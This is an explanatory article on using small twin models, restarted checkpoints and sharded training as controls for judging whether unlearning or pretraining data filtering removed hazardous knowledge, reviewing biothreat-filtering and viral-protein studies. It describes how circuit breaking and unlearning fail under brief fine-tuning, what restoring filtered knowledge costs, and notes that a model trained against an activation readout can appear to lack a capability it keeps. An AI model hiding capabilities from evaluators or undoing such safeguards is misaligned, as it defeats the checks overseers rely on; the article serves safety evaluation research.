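# Small-scale and partial retraining as substitutes for retraining a frontier model without given data

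## What retraining from scratch would show, and the three substitutes for it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It is trained on a corpus cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). After each batch of tokens, an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions a little. Any information the finished model can give about chemistry, French or the law comes from that corpus. The cleanest way to find out what one part of the corpus contributed is to train the model again without that part and compare the two models. For a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable of its day, a second run costs too much. Researchers instead use three cheaper substitutes: pairs of small models, runs restarted partway through, and training split into parts that a developer can redo separately.

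The case for such a control is clearest in safety work. Suppose a developer has tried to remove from a model knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. An evaluator searches the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer, and finds no trace of that knowledge. The evaluator can't tell from this result whether the knowledge is absent or the search missed it.

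Dingeto (2026) built a search of this kind in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*. It presents a multiple-choice question, reads the activations at the end of each option, and picks the option that the model internally treats as correct. Guessing would score 0.25. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, the readout scored 0.85 on hazardous subjects. After unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, it scored 0.39, about the same as the 0.35 it reached on questions the model had never been able to answer. The low score does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Dingeto states that the readout finds nothing both when knowledge has been erased and when the model never had it, and that light further training can bring some of the erased material back. A model trained against the readout can also appear to lack a capability that it still has.

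The evaluator lacks a reference model that is certain not to know the concept. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal reference as a model trained from scratch on a corpus that provably excludes the concept, but rules this out as prohibitively expensive. Instead, it compares a model's internal response to Harry Potter with its response to fictitious authors invented for a benchmark, about whom no model can have read anything. The paper's measure separates the two in all ten models tested. However, because the fictitious authors are a different subject, the comparison does not show how a model that had never read Harry Potter would respond to questions about Harry Potter, and such a model would still have read a good deal about boarding schools and wizards.

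### Why a suppressed model is the wrong comparison

Experiments on fine-tuning show why a model that has stopped producing the knowledge can't stand in for one that never learned it. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller and usually narrower set of data.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small networks on sequences from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of the grammar's rules. The deleted rules soon vanished from the output, but almost nothing had changed internally. A sequence with a deleted rule still produced nearly the same activations as one with an equivalent retained rule, and the networks could still use deleted rules in the context to predict what came next. That ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning. An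 eight-layer model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone behaved similarly. It stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal handling of French broke down only after step 100. Before that breakdown, the model started writing French again as soon as French text returned to the training data.

Simple scaling explains the gap. Adam, the optimizer in the grammar experiments, uses running estimates of each parameter's recent gradients (the directions in which the data push it) to rescale every update to roughly the size of the learning rate η. If successive updates push a parameter the same way, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they point in random directions, it moves only about η√t. Covering a fixed distance d therefore takes about d/η steps in the first case and (d/η)² in the second. When Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate,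 disappearance from the output took a number of steps proportional to 1/η, while loss of the internal representation took a number proportional to 1/η². The fine-tuning data push directly against the old output, but only accumulated noise wears down the underlying representation, which a model that never saw the data would not have.

Further training can reveal differences between an unlearned model and one retrained from scratch. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) worked with image classifiers that scored around 50% on the forgotten images after unlearning. Fine-tuning on the retained images alone raised that score to nearly 100%. They report that a classifier retrained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50%. So two models with the same score could differ entirely in what they still contained. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial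 Interpretability* (2026) offers a mechanism from networks trained on logical clauses, where fine-tuning on unrelated clauses moved the weights almost entirely back along the path of the erasure.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing safeguards added to language models after training consistently fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The paper's models, trained from the start without text on dual-use biology, resisted up to 10,000 steps.

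The contrast does not hold everywhere. *UNO* (2025) reports the same comparison for image generators. Every unlearned model recovered more of the forgotten class than the retrained model did on pictures of celebrity faces, but less on handwritten digits. These were single runs. They also show why a retrained model is useful, since without it nobody could have told which case applied. The comparison is missing for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, because training the generator from scratch took too much compute.

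### The quantity wanted

A never-exposed model starts from random initial weights and trains on a corpus from which someone has removed the target data. Let D be the full corpus, F the target data and D∖F what remains. Let N be the number of parameters, T the training procedure, and s the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. T(N, D, s) is then one finished model. If S is a score on the forget domain, the subject matter of F, the wanted quantity is

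Δ = [average over s of S(T(N, D, s))] − [average over s of S(T(N, D∖F, s))].

S can be accuracy on a test, a readout of the activations, or accuracy after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. Given the experiments above, the last is the most informative. Both terms use the same N because a larger model learns more from the same text and infers more from neighbouring text, so a never-exposed model of a different size would mix the effect of size with the effect of the data. A second comparison, on the retain domain (the subjects on which performance should stay the same), checks that removing F did not make the model worse overall.

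A model retrained without the data to be forgotten rarely scores zero on them. In one classification experiment in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), the original model scored 100% on those data, and retrained models still scored 73.6%, with a spread of 3.5 points. Only the difference of about 26 points measures what training on those examples added; the rest is general ability. An evaluator who looked at the score alone could misjudge the unlearning methods in the same experiment. One method's score of 36.2% does not show better forgetting, because the model failed on examples that a model never trained on them would mostly get right. Another method averaged 69.4%, close to the retrained models, but with a spread of 18.5 points, so any single run could have landed far from them.

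This is why the definition needs an average over seeds. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 works on forgetting in machine learning, defines unlearning as exact if, for every set of possible parameter values, the procedure is as likely to end in that set as training on D∖F would be. The target is therefore a distribution of models, and at larger sizes researchers can seldom train enough models to sample it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used three seeds for each model below 2 billion parameters and one seed at 2 billion and above.

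### What each substitute changes

As a rule of thumb, the training run behind each term in Δ takes about 6 × N × (number of tokens) arithmetic operations. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which computes the adjustments to the parameters, takes about twice as many operations. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 2.3 × 10²² operations per model.

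The first substitute is a scaled-down twin pair, two small models trained the same way except that only one model's training data includes F. It uses a smaller N and a smaller corpus D, and keeps everything else the same. Compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so training compute is 120 × N², and a model with a tenth of the parameters needs a hundredth of the compute. A twin pair at that size therefore takes 2% of the compute of one full run. Both terms of Δ can then be measured by actual training, with several seeds if the compute budget allows, but they are measured on a different and weaker model.

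Restarting from a checkpoint, a copy of the training run saved partway through, keeps the target model's full size. The checkpoint must include the optimizer state, such as Adam's running estimates, as well as the weights, or training won't resume properly. The developer takes a pre-exposure checkpoint, saved before any of F appeared, and trains onward on the rest of the corpus with F removed. This avoids repeating the earlier training, but every restarted run shares that training, so averaging over seeds covers only the variation that arises after the checkpoint.

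The harder condition is that such a checkpoint must exist. O'Brien and colleagues trained in two phases, of 500 billion and then 50 billion tokens, so a restart between them would repeat only about 9% of the run. But their stricter filter also flagged 8.4% of the documents in the first phase. A subject scattered through web text appears almost from the first batch, so a restart is better suited to material that arrives late and all at once. A developer can arrange this in advance. One method that Roland and colleagues compare is to train a base model without the sensitive subjects, then add each one in a separate branch.

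Sharding changes T. The developer divides the corpus into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove F, the developer retrains only the models whose shards contained it. The result meets the standard of exact unlearning for the sharded system, because training that system without F could have produced it. But if the target model came from one ordinary run over the whole corpus, the result shows the effect of removing F under a different training procedure from the one used to build the target.

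### Measuring the gap in compute

Most of the twin-pair experiments report loss, the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that came next. Lower loss is better, but differences in loss are hard to interpret because each further reduction takes more compute than the last. Two groups therefore express the difference as an amount of compute.

Suppose an unfiltered model and an otherwise identical filtered model each train for 1,000 units of compute. The filtered model finishes with a loss of 3.2 on the forget domain, which the unfiltered model reached after 50 units. The compute slowdown is 1,000 / 50 = 20, meaning the filtered model needed 20 times as much compute to reach that loss. The compute ratio is the inverse, 50 / 1,000 = 0.05, meaning the filtered model does as well on the forget domain as the unfiltered one did after 5% of its training. If filtering had made no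 difference, both numbers would be 1. As removal becomes more thorough, the slowdown rises without limit and the ratio falls toward 0.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports the slowdown. For its largest models, at 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown on medical text was about 30 when the filter dropped whole documents and more than 7,000 when it removed individual tokens. Roland and colleagues report the ratio. In a small test on children's stories, a model that had seen no stories in the category "A Deadline or Time Limit" still reached a ratio of 0.65 on them, which is a slowdown of about 1.5. Presumably a model can learn most of what it needs to predict a story about a deadline from the other stories.

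The two papers' results are not exact reciprocals, because the groups estimate the matching compute from different curves. Rathi and Radford interpolate between finished unfiltered models of several sizes, while Roland and colleagues fit a curve to the loss of a single unfiltered run as it trains. A huge slowdown also need not mean a huge difference in loss. If loss fell as compute to the power −0.05 (an illustrative value), a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss about 56% higher.

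### The proxy and the target

An evaluator using any of these substitutes has to determine whether removing F removed the knowledge from the proxy model (the smaller or partly retrained one) and whether removing F would have removed it from the target model. Evidence on one question may be of little help in answering the other.

The first is an ordinary experimental question, though D∖F is seldom completely free of the material it is meant to exclude. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents. Some of those documents contained scraps of French, and the trained model could still produce basic French. Comparing the filtered proxy with its unfiltered twin, before and after fine-tuning, can show how much the filter missed in the proxy's data.

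The second requires extrapolating from a small proxy, which can be too weak to support it. Rathi and Radford filtered out medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material because they could not train models large enough to show actual dangerous capabilities. Even on medical exam questions, their smaller unfiltered models did too poorly to reveal whether filtering had any effect. A Δ near zero between such a model and its filtered twin means only that neither learned the subject.

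Where the signal is strong enough to measure, the compute gap between filtered and unfiltered models has so far widened with size. Roland and colleagues find this from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but have not verified the trend at frontier scale. They suggest that small models gain mostly general language skill from the removed text, which they can learn equally well from other text, while larger models gain more from its subject matter. However, the gap could narrow if models that learn more from each example also learn more from whatever the filter missed, as GPT-2's French suggests they may.

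## Filtered and unfiltered twins of 6.9 billion parameters

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained twins with 6.9 billion parameters, larger than those of Rathi and Radford or of Roland and colleagues. O'Brien's team released the models, so outside researchers can examine them directly. The work first appeared in August 2025, and the team published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

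All the models share the same architecture and training settings. The first 500 billion training tokens come from a cleaned collection of English web pages. The last 50 billion, the annealing phase, mix more web pages with scientific papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer material. The team put more science into this phase than is usual so that the unfiltered model would know enough biology for any loss from filtering to be measurable. One model trains on the full corpus, and the others train on what remains after a filter removes text containing "proxy" biothreat knowledge, meaning facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what someone planning an attack would need.

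Removing documents shortens the corpus, so a single pass over what was left would have given the filtered models less training than their unfiltered twin. The team instead trained them slightly past one pass, until they too reached 550 billion tokens. The filtered models therefore differ from their twin in having trained on some harmless documents twice, as well as in the missing text.

The chips performed about 3.1 × 10²² operations per run, more than the 2.3 × 10²² that the rule of thumb gives, mainly because the team saved memory by recomputing intermediate values instead of storing them. The extra operations add no training, so the lower figure is the right one for comparisons with other models. One run used 128 Nvidia H100 chips for about five days, or 15,632 chip-hours. The compute contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000.

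### What the filter removed

The filter works in two stages. The first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from research papers that experts had labelled as containing proxy knowledge. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stay in the corpus. A small classifier then decides which of the remaining documents to discard.

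The team combined the stages in several ways. The strong filter skips the classifier and discards every document that the list flags, which removes 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in annealing. The weak filter treats the first phase the same way but uses the classifier during annealing, where it discards 4.96% of documents and replaces them with documents that the list flagged but the classifier cleared.

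On a labelled test set that included web pages, the list caught 98% of the documents with proxy knowledge, but only 44% of the documents it flagged had any. The strong filter must therefore have removed much harmless science. The 98% figure is less certain for the web at large, because most of the labelled examples were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, and relevant facts can also appear in news stories or lecture notes that look quite different.

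The full two-stage filter, applied to both phases, took 2.6 × 10²⁰ GPU operations, or 0.83% of the compute for one training run. That figure covers everything from generating the classifier's training examples to scanning the corpus, and the scanning took less than a third of it. For anyone who wants a never-exposed model as a control, nearly all the extra compute therefore goes to the second training run.

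### Scores with and without the data

The forget-domain test is WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option questions. Guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest option scores 46% because the correct answer is often the longest. O'Brien and colleagues therefore built two stricter versions. One drops 405 questions that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone. The other, the cloze version, never shows the options together. The model assigns a probability to each answer separately, and the answer with the highest length-adjusted probability counts as its choice.

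| Accuracy (%) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice without the 405 questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

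Both filtered models score near chance on the cloze version. With 1,076 questions, the standard error of a chance score is about 1.3 points, so neither score differs reliably from 25%. This is the best evidence in the table that the filtered models lack the knowledge, but it is imprecise because the unfiltered twin scores only 11 points above chance. Given sampling error alone, the strongly filtered model could have kept up to about a fifth of that margin, and the weakly filtered model up to about two fifths.

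The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret. The unfiltered model scores 18 points above chance and the weakly filtered model 9, so filtering removed only half of the margin. The rest could be knowledge that the filter missed or skill at eliminating bad options. Two other results point toward the second explanation. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the models' activations that would raise their scores, which worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version but failed on the cloze version. When they trained filtered models on synthetic documents full of false biology, the scores often went up. False documents can't teach correct facts, so they suspect that the models had become better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

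Such test-taking skill seems to differ between the twins, so it doesn't cancel out when their scores are compared. On the 405 discarded questions, the unfiltered model scored 73.3% and the strongly filtered one 49.1%, a far larger gap than on the questions that remained. Presumably, spotting the option that sounds right takes some familiarity with the subject, and the filter removed that too.

The team tested a simpler explanation for the lower scores, unfamiliarity with the question format. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the list of terms flagged. Both models gained about 2 points on the stricter multiple-choice version, and the gap between them stayed at just under 10 points.

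Differences on the general benchmarks are mostly small. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter caused no measurable drop. The weakly filtered model gained 7 points on LAMBADA, but another table in the same paper gives the unfiltered model 51.9% on that test instead of 47.1%, which would cut the gain to about 2 points. It is safer to conclude that filtering did no obvious general damage than that it helped.

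### Fine-tuning as a test of absence

Before any fine-tuning, these scores would have misled an evaluator about which model had the least knowledge. The team also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This further training scrambles a model's activations on forbidden subjects. On the multiple-choice version, the circuit-broken models scored slightly lower than the filtered ones, even though they had been trained on the unfiltered corpus.

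Fine-tuning reversed the order. The most informative run used Wikipedia text with no particular connection to biothreats. Like the retained images in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiment, such text can bring back suppressed knowledge but teaches little of what is missing. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working after training on this text. The filtered models' scores did not change, as should happen with a model that has never seen the material.

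In the harsher test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the expert-labelled papers themselves, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. These papers include sources from which experts wrote the WMDP-Bio questions. Every model improved, but the filtered models were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered baseline at the end. The circuit-broken model returned to baseline levels after only a little of this training. Because the training text contains the answers, the relevant result for the filtered models is how slowly they approached the baseline, and the rise in their scores is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

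*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) gives a much less reassuring figure for the same experiment, estimating that someone could reverse the filtering for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that their fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which Maiwald and colleagues take to cover all four runs. On that reading, one run of the more thorough kind, which adjusts every parameter, needs close to 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour. The operation count supports this, since 305 million tokens would take a single H100 about nine hours at the speed of the original pretraining.

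But the $50 run did not fully restore the filtered models' performance. Maiwald and colleagues write that up to 305 million tokens "recover the lost performance", whereas the models had still not caught up after that many. The experiment therefore gives only a lower bound on the compute a filtered model needs to match its unfiltered twin. For this model and these papers, the compute needed is more than about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/1,800 of the pretraining run. Full recovery may still be inexpensive, since O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more steps would add very little expense. But the fine-tuning had already gone through the papers twice, and the model may learn less from further passes over the same text.

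Both groups also agree that the price excludes the cost of the data. Maiwald and colleagues assume that a suitable collection is already available. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for producing the WMDP datasets and tests, and they expect good fine-tuning data to be a tighter constraint than compute.

If the filtered knowledge can be restored for $50 or even $500, that is a serious weakness for someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights. It matters much less for judging whether the knowledge was absent beforehand, because a model with no knowledge of a subject can still learn it from enough concentrated text, and 305 million tokens is a lot of text on one subject. The filtered models did not regain the facts from unrelated text, so they can serve as a reference for how a model behaves without that knowledge, even if filtering gives weak protection against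 deliberate retraining.

### What the pair leaves open

A filtered model can still use the information it lacks when someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract and nearly matched the unfiltered baseline with it. They suggest that a model performs best when it combines stored knowledge with information in the prompt. The pair is therefore a control for knowledge in the weights, but it can't show how much a filtered model would help someone who also gave it a search tool.

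WMDP-Bio measures recall of background facts, so a good score does not mean that a model could guide anyone through laboratory work. The test is also unusually well matched to the filter, because the team built the filter's list of terms from the same collection of papers that supplied some of the questions. Facts outside that collection may have survived filtering more often than the cloze score of 24.4% suggests.

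The result also may not extend to everything a developer might want to remove. O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar comparison on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of them trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to make it comply by putting examples in the prompt. They speculate that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but fails for dispositions, which a model can pick up without any particular fact. The test used small models.

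O'Brien and colleagues list one trained model for each filter setting, which limits what the smaller differences can show. Their error bars come from repeating the attacks on a finished model, so they do not show how much the results would vary if pretraining were repeated with a new random seed. The released files include only one first-phase checkpoint for each way of filtering that phase, so the strong and weak models presumably share their first 500 billion tokens of training.

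Four filtered models, covering every combination of the one-stage and two-stage filters across the two phases, serve in place of repeated seeds. Their cloze scores run from 24.4% to 26.8%, all far below the unfiltered model's 36.3%, and seed variation alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. The ranking of the filters is less certain, because the differences between them are only 1 or 2 points and could easily be noise. The strong filter discarded more text than the weak one, yet its model did slightly worse on the cloze version and slightly better on multiple choice.

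These results come from a single model size, and the models are rather weak for that size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and it finished at 52.8%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model that is only slightly larger but was trained on far more data, scores 72.4%. O'Brien and colleagues leave the trend across model sizes to future work.

### Anthropic's smaller effect

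In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported a similar experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models from scratch. To give both twins the same number of training examples, they drew the filtered set from a larger pool. This avoids the repeated documents in O'Brien and colleagues' design, but the filtered twin trained on some documents that the other did not.

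Chen and colleagues describe their model only as "medium" in size, so its compute can't be compared with the 2.3 × 10²² operations of the EleutherAI runs. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. They call this a 33% reduction because they measure from the 25% expected by chance. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that level, and the filtered model lost 2.9 of those points. General knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop, while the mathematics results were too noisy to interpret clearly.

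On the same scale, O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed 42% to 46% of the margin on the full WMDP-Bio set. The two sets of questions may not match, but the effects are closer than the papers' headlines suggest. Anthropic's filtered model is still a much weaker control for absent knowledge, because it kept two thirds of its twin's margin over chance and had no cloze test to show whether that reflected knowledge or skill with the format. Chen and colleagues also left fine-tuning to future work, so they did not measure how quickly the lost part of the margin would return.

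Their comparison of filters is the more useful result for anyone planning a twin experiment. They first tested candidate classifiers on synthetic documents with known labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they tried using it to check the small model's results. The twin trained on data from this two-step filter scored slightly higher on weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. The small classifier on its own produced the 33% reduction. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents, a problem that appeared only when they trained the models.

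## Viral proteins removed from protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters

Finding a trend across model sizes requires a scale ladder, which repeats the same twin experiment at several sizes. Maiwald and colleagues built one from protein models, with filtered and unfiltered twins at 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. The forget domain is easier to separate from the rest of the data than a subject in web text is, because public databases record which organism a protein comes from. The team could therefore remove viral proteins by label, without a classifier to judge documents.

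### What a protein language model predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. A protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. During training it receives chains with gaps at up to 15% of the positions and assigns a probability to each amino acid that could fill a gap. The loss is calculated as it is for text, using natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. A model that guessed evenly among the 20 amino acids would have a loss of 3.0 nats. A model with a loss of 1.05 nats is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely amino acids.

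Maiwald and colleagues added two tests that are closer to what biologists want from such models. The first compares a model's scores for mutations with published measurements of how those mutations change a protein's behaviour. The model scores each mutation by how probable the new amino acid is compared with the original one. The rank correlation between the scores and the measurements is 1 if the model puts the mutations in the right order and about 0 if it does no better than chance. The benchmark has 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on non-viral ones. The second test measures how well the models' internal values can be used to predict which distant parts of a chain touch once the protein has folded.

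The team trained models on a set of about 49.5 million sequences and on four filtered versions of it. Each filter in the table removes everything that the filter above it removes.

| Filter | Sequences removed | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
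| All viruses and similar non-viral proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |

The broadest filter also removes non-viral proteins that are at least 30% identical to a viral one, because a model could otherwise learn about viruses from them. These non-viral proteins make up about four fifths of what the filter removes.

Each of the 23 runs lasted 150,000 steps, or about 315 billion tokens, regardless of model size, so the smallest models trained on about 39,000 tokens per parameter and the largest on 105. The team trained one model for each combination of size and corpus, except that it skipped the two narrowest filters at 3 billion parameters.

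### How the gap grows with size

The next table compares models trained without any viral proteins with their unfiltered twins.

| Parameters | Change in loss on viral proteins (nats) | Change in rank correlation on viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 |

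Filtering hurt larger models more on both measures. (One caption in the paper reverses the sign of the change in loss, but the text and graphs both show that filtering raised it.) On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size.

The gap opened because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest size to the largest, their rank correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, compared with 0.071 for the filtered models. On non-viral proteins the two rises were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. On viral proteins, the filtered models made about 36% of the improvement that the unfiltered models did, with a 95% interval from 13% to 60%. This improvement presumably came from general rules about proteins, which the filtered models could learn from cellular proteins.

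The fall in rank correlation was statistically significant only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. An evaluator who trained models no larger than 150 million parameters would have found no reliable effect and might have concluded that viral data don't matter for predicting mutations. Loss was a more sensitive measure and differed significantly even at 8 million parameters, though by very little. The folding test's sensitivity was between the two, with precision on viral proteins dropping by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8 at 3 billion.

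These significance tests cover variation between proteins and between experiments but not between seeds, because each model was trained with only one. The gap in loss grew steadily over the five model sizes, so a fluke is unlikely, but the rate of growth is less certain. The gap grew by about 0.05 nats at each of the last three four- to fivefold increases in model size. Five points are too few to show whether that continues beyond 3 billion parameters.

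The gap also depends on how long the models train. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.058 nats after 25,000 steps and by 0.147 after 150,000. Maiwald and colleagues copied the architecture of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models that trained for 500,000 steps. They expect longer training would have widened the gap further.

### One virus family behind most of the loss

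At 650 million parameters, the loss rose by an average of 0.125 nats, but no group of viruses in the test was close to that average. The increase was 0.361 nats for human-infecting viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens. For the other four groups, it ranged from 0.008 nats (influenza A) to 0.070 nats (the listed pathogens).

At 3 billion parameters, Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, accounts for about 77.5% of the total increase in loss but only 926 of the 5,161 viral test proteins. The average increase is roughly 0.7 nats per retroviral protein and 0.05 per other viral protein, assuming that the smallest families, which the 77.5% figure excludes, contributed little.

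The mix of proteins in the test also raises the average. Phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and unclassified viruses make up 70% of the viral sequences that the filter removed but 28% of the test, and filtering barely affected them. Weighting each group by its share of the removed sequences would lower the average at 650 million parameters from 0.125 nats to 0.07 or less.

Filtering reduced the accuracy of mutation-effect predictions just as unevenly. The 3-billion-parameter model's rank correlation fell by an average of 0.124 across all 31 experiments, but by 0.342 in the six on retroviruses and only 0.018 in nine on influenza's family. Without the six retroviral experiments, the average fall is about 0.07. The filtered model is therefore a reasonable control for ignorance of retroviruses but a useless one for influenza, where it performs almost as well as the unfiltered model.

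A small gap between the filtered and unfiltered models can mean that the filtered model learned the material from other proteins, or that neither model learned it. Maiwald and colleagues find some support for the second explanation. In their two largest sizes, filtering tended to hurt predictions most for the families that the unfiltered model predicted best, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Vieira, Lin and Wilke (2026), in *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models*, also found weak performance without filtering. They trained predictors of mutation effects on the internal representations of ESM-2 and the newer ESM C, which had both trained on viral proteins, and the predictors still did systematically worse on viral datasets than on cellular ones.

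It is less clear why retroviruses stand out. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found that they also stood out in ESM C, as one of two families whose proteins became much easier to predict in larger models. They suggest that related proteins from ordinary cells, where mobile stretches of DNA carry similar genes, help the models predict retroviral ones. But if those related proteins were enough, the filtered models would have learned retroviral proteins from them and lost little. Perhaps the related proteins help a large model use retroviral examples but cannot replace those examples.

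When the team removed only some virus families from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model, performance fell largely on those families. Knowledge of one family seems to depend mainly on data from that family, which is more encouraging for anyone who wants a control for a narrow subject.

### The cost of catching up

Maiwald and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning compute a filtered model needs to perform as well as its unfiltered counterpart on the forget domain. They trained the filtered models further on the withheld proteins and tested them at intervals. The 3-billion-parameter model with the broadest filter needed the most compute, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations), to match its counterpart's loss on phages and unclassified viruses. That is 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Matching the counterpart on mutation effects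 took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs.

At the same prices, pretraining the model once would cost roughly $19,000, so catching up took between 1/400 and 1/240 of the original compute. The 6.9-billion-parameter language model of O'Brien and colleagues was still behind its twin after retraining with about 1/1,800 of its original compute, which is consistent with it needing a similar fraction to catch up.

The compute needed for recovery does not follow the size of the loss. At 650 million parameters, the model had caught up on two of the five virus groups by the first test, at 0.6 exaFLOPs or less, while phages and unclassified viruses took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs. Recovery on the other families took about as much compute when the team left retroviral proteins out of the fine-tuning data, so the retroviruses don't account for the estimate.

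A recovered model also differs slightly from its twin. At 650 million parameters, fine-tuning raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, a larger increase than filtering had caused. A model can also recover on average but still fall short on individual experiments. On a second benchmark of 45 viral experiments, each model remained more than 0.05 below its twin's rank correlation on up to two experiments at the end of fine-tuning, and the largest shortfall was 0.136.

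### Whether larger models need a larger share

When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical text, the larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up with their unfiltered twins. Maiwald and colleagues report the opposite for loss on viral proteins. They explain that larger models improve faster with each step of fine-tuning, but start so much further behind that they still need a larger share.

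Some or all of the disagreement could come from the pretraining budgets. A token takes about as much compute in fine-tuning as in pretraining, so the share of compute is about equal to the share of tokens. Let R be the number of tokens a filtered model needs to catch up. Maiwald and colleagues used a fixed budget, so their share is R / 315 billion, which grows whenever R does. Rathi and Radford used compute-optimal training, so their share for a model with N parameters is R / 20N, which shrinks as the model grows unless R grows at least as fast as N. If a model ten times larger needs three times as many tokens to catch up, its share triples under the fixed budget and falls by 70% under the compute-optimal one.

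The protein results fit this account. The table converts the reported operations into tokens and divides them by each kind of budget.

| Parameters | Tokens to match the twin's loss (billions) | Share of 315 billion | Share of 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.26–0.39 | 0.08–0.12% | 9–13% |
| 650 million | 0.92–1.05 | 0.29–0.33% | 7–8% |
| 3 billion | 0.79–1.31 | 0.25–0.42% | 1.3–2.2% |

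The share falls with model size under the compute-optimal budget, as it did for Rathi and Radford. The rise under the fixed budget is clear only from 150 million to 650 million parameters. The ranges for the two largest models overlap because the team tested the 3-billion-parameter model at only four points. The results for mutation effects are better evidence that the rise continues. On that measure, the 3-billion-parameter model needed 0.26 to 0.39 billion tokens, compared with 0.13 to 0.26 billion for the 650-million-parameter model.

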